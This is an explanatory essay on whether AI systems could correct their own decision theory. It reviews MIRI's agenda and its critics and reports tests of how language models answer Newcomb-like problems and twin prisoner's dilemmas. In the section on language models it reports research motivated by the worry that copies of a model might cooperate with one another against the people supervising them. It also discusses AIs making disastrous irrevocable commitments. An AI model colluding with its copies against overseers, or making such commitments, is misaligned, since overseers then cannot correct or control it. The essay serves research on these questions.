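Tyre's question assumes that a clever enough AI would recognise a bad decision theory as bad. Intelligence tends to correct false beliefs, because evidence against them keeps arriving. It doesn't obviously correct values, since an AI that wants paperclips can become much cleverer and still want them. One participant in the 2026 discussion thought decision theory was more like values, because CDT and EDT agents would modify themselves into different kinds of agent. Another found this extremely unlikely, and asked whether greater intelligence doesn't reliably make an agent cooperate with its own copies.

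A CDT agent would only partly correct its decision theory. It will rewrite itself to cooperate with copies whose behaviour depends causally on the rewriting, but not with a copy too far away for any signal to reach. An EDT agent would have reason to cooperate with both. The critic accepted that convergence would be incomplete, as it is with probabilities. People who start with different beliefs usually come to agree as evidence accumulates, but someone who begins by giving the truth a probability of zero never will. Decision theories might likewise fall into classes, with agents converging inside each class. The critic guessed that all real minds would end up in the same class, but said that nobody had studied this.

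Jesse Clifton and a co-author argue that "winning" gives very little guidance in choosing between CDT, EDT and LDT. One-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem disagree about what counts as winning, and an AI that tried to adopt the winning theory would presumably judge this by the standard it already has.

A CDT agent would therefore fix only the faults that it judges harmful by its own standards. These probably include the more practical ones, such as giving in to any blackmailer who will inspect its code next year. It would keep the faults that involve predictions already made or agents it can't affect. Whether those faults matter depends on how common such cases are, and intelligence alone can't make a CDT agent care about them.

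The participant who likened decision theory to values also suggested making AIs "decision-theoretically corrigible" as a remedy. Such an AI would avoid acts that rely on a decision theory people might reject on reflection, and would help people work out which theory they accept. Its makers wouldn't need a finished theory, but the AI would have to notice when its plans depended on a disputed theory.

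### Trusting an AI with the problem

Even if an AI is willing to change its decision theory, people need some reason to trust the result. Soares and Fallenstein chose the topics of MIRI's 2014 agenda partly because they thought people couldn't safely delegate them to machines. But they would let a capable automated engineer work on computer vision even if its own vision were poor. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to see better, and people know roughly what seeing better means. Soares and Fallenstein consider it risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what it involves. For example, someone who understands ideal Bayesian inference could ask a machine for better approximations to it. It would be much harder to ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims" without ever having heard of probability theory.

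An AI is poorly placed to correct its own decision theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) has no motive to find a theory that is better by any standard but its own, and people can't yet say what makes one decision theory better than another.

Yudkowsky had made a similar objection in 2012. He was sceptical of any proposal to have an AI compute the answer to a philosophical question that its makers could not solve. He wrote that such questions are hard because "we don't know what procedure will output the right answer", and that anyone who had the procedure could probably find the answer with little computing power. He asked readers to imagine someone claiming to have written a program that would solve the problem of free will in a thousand years of processor time, and asked why anyone would believe its output.

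MIRI, however, was open to correct reasoning arising in an AI incidentally, without being programmed in. Bensinger said this would be fine as long as the AI ended up safe and its makers could still see the properties that made it safe.

Dai has argued for nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's view. In 2019 he wrote that human research was unlikely to settle decision theory definitively enough in the foreseeable future, so people would have to make sure that any potentially superintelligent AI could find and fix the flaws in its own theory. No formal definition of a flaw exists, and any definition might itself be flawed. However long researchers search for mistakes, they cannot know that they have found them all. Dai thought it would be dangerous to use superhuman amounts of computation for anything but philosophy until that philosophical work had established what to do next.

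In 2026 he repeated that a seed AI would ideally solve decision theory for itself "by doing good philosophy". He did not think this was safe by default, and saw a serious risk that an AI would do bad philosophy. He worried less that it would settle on CDT or Son-of-CDT than that it would make a subtler mistake, such as losing a commitment race by simulating another agent for too long.

Critics told Dai in 2019 that relying on a safe AI to solve decision theory was circular, because people would have to solve decision theory to build a safe AI. They asked how people could trust an AI to remove flaws from its decision theory if people couldn't check that the theory was free of them. One critic allowed that an exploitable AI might be acceptable if it would repair itself within a century and nobody was likely to exploit it before then, but saw no reason to stop trying to get the theory right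 from the start.

Dai replied that finding a good method could be easier than finding the answer directly. To factor a large number, for example, it is better to look for an algorithm than to start trying factors. The comparison weakens Yudkowsky's claim that a procedure would make the answer easy to get, since a known algorithm can still need an enormous amount of computing. But anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors, and there is no such check on a decision theory.

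Dai's main reply was that metaphilosophy may tolerate larger initial errors than decision theory. A way of doing philosophy that starts out somewhat wrong might correct itself, because philosophy includes criticising its own methods, whereas a wrong decision theory may stay wrong, as CDT does in Yudkowsky's argument. Dai's evidence was that humans don't seem to have started near the correct decision theory, but plausibly do have a way of doing philosophy that leads towards the correct one. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin because nobody has a finished example of correct philosophy to compare with the human kind.

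Dai described two ways to build such an AI. Its makers could have it use the minds of human philosophers as a black box, without understanding what philosophers do, or they could understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm. The algorithm is a long way off. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he reported that he wasn't making much progress alone and that almost nobody else was interested. He would have preferred the world to hold off building such AI until people had studied the problem exhaustively, but did not think this feasible.

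### What an AI should understand first

Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the agenda on safe Pareto improvements, proposed a narrower target in 2025. He wanted AIs to become wiser before doing anything irreversible in highly unfamiliar territory. He was particularly concerned with ideas that help to define what would count as a catastrophic mistake, but where no one can objectively verify which view is correct. Decision theory is one such idea, along with metaphilosophy, the standards for rational belief, and how to act when one hasn't thought of some of the possibilities.

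In his illustration, two copies of an aligned and extremely capable AI are deciding whether to cooperate with superintelligences in other universes. One copy estimates a 0.213 chance that some of those superintelligences reason as it does. Asked why it trusts the principles behind that estimate, it answers that they made its past predictions accurate. But that doesn't show that the principles apply here, where it may never learn the outcome. The copies consider asking more copies, and then consulting an idealised version of their developers' beliefs, but they don't know what "idealised" should mean.

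DiGiovanni concluded that people can't leave all such questions to AI, because the first AIs to take them over must start with suitable attitudes. Suppose that, as a sensible precaution, an AI commits to doing whatever a maximally wise version of its present self would want, and defines "wise" using its present rules for assigning probabilities. If it later rejects those rules, the commitment still binds it to them. He favoured commitments that let an agent revise what it means by a good plan, though nobody has specified exactly how they should work. He also left open how much of the groundwork people must do themselves. It would presumably be far less than a finished decision theory, and closer to just building an AI that they can trust to work one out.

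Current AI gives only limited grounds for that trust. In a 2026 interview, the research group Forethought asked Dai whether the wisdom of leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and software can check a formal proof line by line, but there is no similar way to check an argument for paying Omega. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, judged that current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but not as well as doctoral students. This is one person's impression of the models' answers, and it is weak evidence of how reliably they can judge someone else's argument.

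Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build an AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. One plan relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. Human philosophers would train AIs slightly better than themselves, which would then assess the next generation, and so on. Fin Moorhouse of Forethought doubted that such repeated self-evaluation works well enough. A small bias in what the first judges find impressive could also pass from one generation to the next, with nothing outside the process to correct it.

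Another plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, would train several superintelligences to reason by different rules. People would see which did best on questions with checkable answers, in subjects like mathematics, physics and forecasting, and then trust those AIs on questions whose answers can't be checked. This might well eliminate careless reasoners. It would be much less useful for choosing between CDT and EDT, which recommend the same choice in most ordinary problems. The testers could add Newcomb problems, but defenders of CDT and EDT would disagree about which answers were right.

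## Whether the theory bears on AI as it is built

Decision theory has to be solved first only if it will apply to the superhuman AI that people build. In 2016 and 2017, several researchers who shared MIRI's fears about AI doubted that it would. They thought such AI might well come from deep learning, in which a large neural network learns from data and nobody writes down rules for how it should reason. AI has since developed that way, so some of their predictions can now be checked.

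### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, reviewed MIRI's research in 2016 before deciding how much to give it. MIRI sent five results that it considered particularly noteworthy from the previous eighteen months. Open Philanthropy asked for reviews from four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and from eight outside academics, seven of them computer science professors. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research was supposed to make AI safer.

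Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. The fifth concerned how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Both topics belong to HRAD, and Dai's approach to counterfactuals needs probabilities for such mathematical statements. But none of the results was about decision theory, so the reviews are at best indirect evidence about MIRI's work on Newcomb's problem or commitment races.

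Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. MIRI had predicted that reviewers with so little time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, their reaction is weak evidence of the work's quality.

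The advisers generally didn't believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. Their strong consensus was that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its low estimate of the research's potential "particularly tentative", and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest of the four, tended to be the most optimistic.

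Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. It made the grant partly because it doubted its own assessment and partly because MIRI had helped early on to draw attention to the problem of giving AI the right goals. MIRI (2016) accepted many of the criticisms, but replied that two of the papers the reviewers disliked had led directly to a more important result. That result, logical induction, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time.

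A leading machine-learning researcher then reviewed logical induction very favourably, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research, but thought there was now a much stronger case that it had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. That judgement is a good reason to fund a long shot, but it is much weaker than the claim that nobody should build superhuman AI until the research is finished.

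### Dewey's doubts and Soares's reply

Dewey set out his own view in 2017. He had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a crisp statement of its argument, so he reconstructed one:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems people won't be able to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
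3. Even minor mistakes in the design of an advanced AI are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers should therefore start by finding such an account.

Dewey agreed that CDT and the other existing formalisms were unsatisfactory, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he doubted that HRAD would produce an account that fitted real systems. He knew of no one who had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to design or fix an AI system. The closest example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which as far as he knew had only inspired a few researchers. He also thought more AI researchers would have taken up HRAD if it were very promising.

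He gave a mature version of HRAD about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did little other safety research, and about a 10% chance once he allowed for other research. Both estimates are conditional on HRAD reaching maturity, so the chance that it both matures and helps must be lower.

Dewey preferred research on "learning to reason from humans". Developers would train an AI to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of, instead of rewarding it for results and letting it pick up whatever reasoning achieves them. The AI could then reach a harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorse. This could work without a finished decision theory, because people already make decisions without one, using rules of thumb and sanity checks. An AI could learn these too, and could learn to consult someone when a situation is unfamiliar.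 Dewey was about 75% confident that research of this sort was more promising than HRAD. He acknowledged that it might be much harder to build an aligned AI far more powerful than a human in this way, and that some parts of HRAD might be necessary.

Companies have only partly followed this plan. They train language models on human writing and human judgements, but they also reward models for solving mathematics and programming problems correctly, which is closer to the kind of training Dewey wanted to avoid.

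Dewey was "pretty sure" that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward in philosophy, mostly because of conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had studied it seriously. He attributed its lack of support among other philosophers to social dynamics and poor communication. He didn't excuse HRAD's unpopularity among AI researchers in the same way, because he knew of no comparable group of experts who had studied it closely and been impressed. One can therefore accept FDT as a real advance and still expect it to be of little use to engineers.

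Soares replied that the reconstruction was decent but that the third step was wrong, because he didn't think an AI's code had to be free of bugs. He worried about choices that look small early in a design but later make the system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of a string with a special character instead of storing the string's length. That decision was still causing security holes decades later. He thought a serious flaw would most likely keep the AI from working at all. The AI might also be so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to release it, but be unable to fix it in a reasonable time.

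This argument is more believable than the one Dewey reconstructed, but weaker. A careful team without the theory would most likely get stuck, and the danger would come from a team that carried on anyway or from a flaw that nobody noticed. Soares also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory helps, because it combined ideas the field was already using. He preferred the examples of Bayes and Pearl, whose work on probability and causation AI researchers use. Those examples show that basic theory can be useful in AI, but not that AI researchers had to have it first.

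### Messy reasoning

Christiano favoured prosaic alignment, which means trying to align AI built with known machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, summarised his reasons in 2017. Good reasoning may be as messy as biology, which has some large-scale principles but mostly can't be reduced to simple rules. AI researchers have often tried to program in an idealised version of how people do something, which hasn't always produced the most capable systems. The success of deep learning suggests that letting a system learn how to reason usually works better. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and can't expect to invent a better way of building AI than everyone else, so they should look for ways to make the prevailing methods safe.

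Christiano also doubted that decision theory was part of the problem. Humans may not have a decision theory yet, though they might arrive at one after long reflection. An AI that does what people want in the near term would leave them able to reflect. The AI wouldn't need to understand them perfectly. Even a very rough model of human wishes implies that people don't want the AI to kill them. An AI that is roughly right will also ask when it is unsure and avoid manipulating anyone, which lets people correct the remaining errors.

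This argument is convincing for ordinary decisions but less so for a commitment race, since people might approve a disastrous commitment without seeing what is wrong with it, and they couldn't correct it afterwards. The kind of AI Christiano describes would have to avoid irrevocable commitments by default.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in 2018. He expected the first powerful AI systems to be only somewhat more capable than humans and thought that working directly on machine-learning methods would be enough to make them safe. People could then use those systems to help solve agent foundations before building anything much more powerful. He found it plausible that an aligned AI far beyond human ability would require that kind of understanding, and also plausible that it wouldn't, so his objection was mainly to the order in which MIRI wanted to do things.

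He claimed that UDT and logical induction were of little use for understanding AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and that standard machine-learning ideas explained it better. A critic answered that CDT, game theory and probability theory had contributed a lot to how people learned to build such programs, and that a successful theory of agents might one day be as influential. Shah said this would surprise him if powerful AI came soon, because researchers would have to find the theory, understand it deeply and apply it to machine learning before other people built powerful AI without it.

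Some at MIRI expected advanced AI to come closer to an ideal agent because an agent with inconsistent preferences can accept a series of trades that together lose it money. Shah agreed that a capable AI would avoid such losses and would then behave as if it maximised some utility function. But the function could be extremely complicated, and the AI needn't work by calculating the expected utility of every action. So a theory of ideal choice might describe the AI's behaviour correctly but be of very little help in explaining how it works or predicting what it will do next.

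Rice and Manheim add another of Shah's objections, that MIRI's theories will always be too imprecise for anyone to build further layers of theory or engineering on them. They also cite comments Dai made between 2011 and 2015 as the source of his worry that this research could speed up AI. Dai's worry and Shah's objection can't both apply strongly to the same piece of research, because a theory that has no bearing on how companies build AI won't help them build it faster.

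### What happened next

The advisers and Shah were right to take deep learning seriously. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that learned to reason from data, and nobody designed them around UDT or FDT. So people can build very capable AI without a finished decision theory, as Soares and Fallenstein also expected, but this doesn't show that people can align a superintelligent AI without one.

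MIRI added a machine-learning agenda in 2016, and between 2017 and 2020 it focused on new alignment research that involved much more engineering. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its top priority had become public communication and policy change. It had grown more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. The agent foundations team left MIRI that June to work independently, because Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected such research to produce significant results soon enough. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

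This is consistent with believing that the theory was necessary, since someone who thinks that people must solve a problem before building superintelligent AI, and that they won't solve it in time, has good reason to campaign for a halt. But MIRI's leaders had concluded that finishing the theory first was not realistic unless governments stopped the race, and on that point they had come to agree with Shah.

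### How language models answer Newcomb-like questions

Modern AI can at least be tested on decision theory by asking language models questions about it. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave two language models variants of Newcomb's problem and found that both tended to take one box. They tested this because copies of a model that reason this way might cooperate with one another against the people supervising them. In 2024 the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found that generally more capable models were more likely to take one box, as were models that reasoned better about decision theory.

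*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* describes an informal test from early 2026 in which a blogger asked seven leading models for their personal answer to Newcomb's problem. All seven took one box. The blogger then cut the prize in box B from $1,000,000 to $1,001, and two models, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched to taking both. DeepSeek assumed a predictor with 99% accuracy and calculated that one box was worth about $991 and both about $1,010. The blogger took switching as a sign that a model was not reasoning from principle. But with that prize and accuracy, CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking both boxes. Grok did the same calculation and still took one box, which suggests that it had learned the popular answer to Newcomb's problem better than the reasons for it.

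Larger tests give a better idea of what models know. DTBench, written mostly by Oesterheld, has 407 multiple-choice questions with correct answers. The questions concern agents that face accurate predictors or near-copies of themselves. Guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported in August 2026, in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% right.

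The same researchers asked models to rate 1,461 arguments on subjects that included decision theory and AI risk, and compared their ratings with experts'. Even the best models scored well below the estimated ceiling. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments and other experts rated only some, so the scores partly measure agreement with Cooper. However, human experts agreed with each other more than models agreed with them. Models are evidently better at working out what follows in a given problem than at judging arguments, and an AI would need to judge arguments well if people relied on it to finish the theory.

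DTBench also has 130 questions about attitudes, which have no agreed answers. Anthropic used them in evaluating Claude Opus 4.7 and found that its more capable models gave more of the answers that EDT recommends. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on that evaluation, suggests that the models were instead moving towards something like FDT. Researchers who worked on the benchmark replied in the commentary's discussion that EDT and FDT agree on almost all the questions, so the trend fits either theory. They listed 17 questions on which Opus 4.7's answers had not fully agreed with EDT, and FDT gives the same answer as EDT on 13 of them. The model's departures from EDT therefore look more like inconsistency than a tendency towards FDT.

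A model's opinions about decision theory may not match its choices. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-off prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, as a CDT agent would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but never at 100%, which is hard to reconcile with any of the theories.

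The models' written reasoning suggests that those that cooperated did so mainly because they expected to gain by it. They rarely mentioned the welfare of both players. A similarity score alone doesn't determine what an agent should do, because the choice also depends on what the other player does when it doesn't match. With the payoffs in the twins' dilemma, an EDT agent should cooperate only if the similarity is above 50.05%, assuming the other player does the opposite whenever it doesn't match. If the other player instead defects whenever it isn't matching, the threshold is 0.1%. Most models assumed the other player would defect, and a few assumed it would do the opposite.

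Some of the cooperation would also be easy to exploit. Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. An opponent could presumably get these models to cooperate by claiming to resemble them, and then defect. A CDT agent would be safe from this trick, and so would an EDT or FDT agent that checked the claim.

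Developers may also change a model's decision theory without meaning to. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment in which researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. A player who cooperated lost one point and gave the other player two. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the researchers scored each attempt by its choice's average payoff against the other 15. They then reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average.

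Suppose eight attempts cooperate and eight defect. A cooperator meets seven cooperators among its 15 opponents and averages 2 × 7/15 − 1, or about −0.07 points. A defector meets eight and averages 2 × 8/15, or about 1.07. The training therefore reinforces defection until every attempt defects and scores zero, even though each would have scored one point if all had cooperated.

After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory when asked in the abstract. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by comparison, each named FDT as the correct theory 100 times out of 100. The researchers think it very unlikely that companies would train their models on games this simple, and they don't know how strong the effect would be in more realistic training with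 several agents. They think further training might easily reverse the effect. A developer could use the attitude questions to notice such a shift without a finished decision theory, but would still have to decide which answers the model should give.
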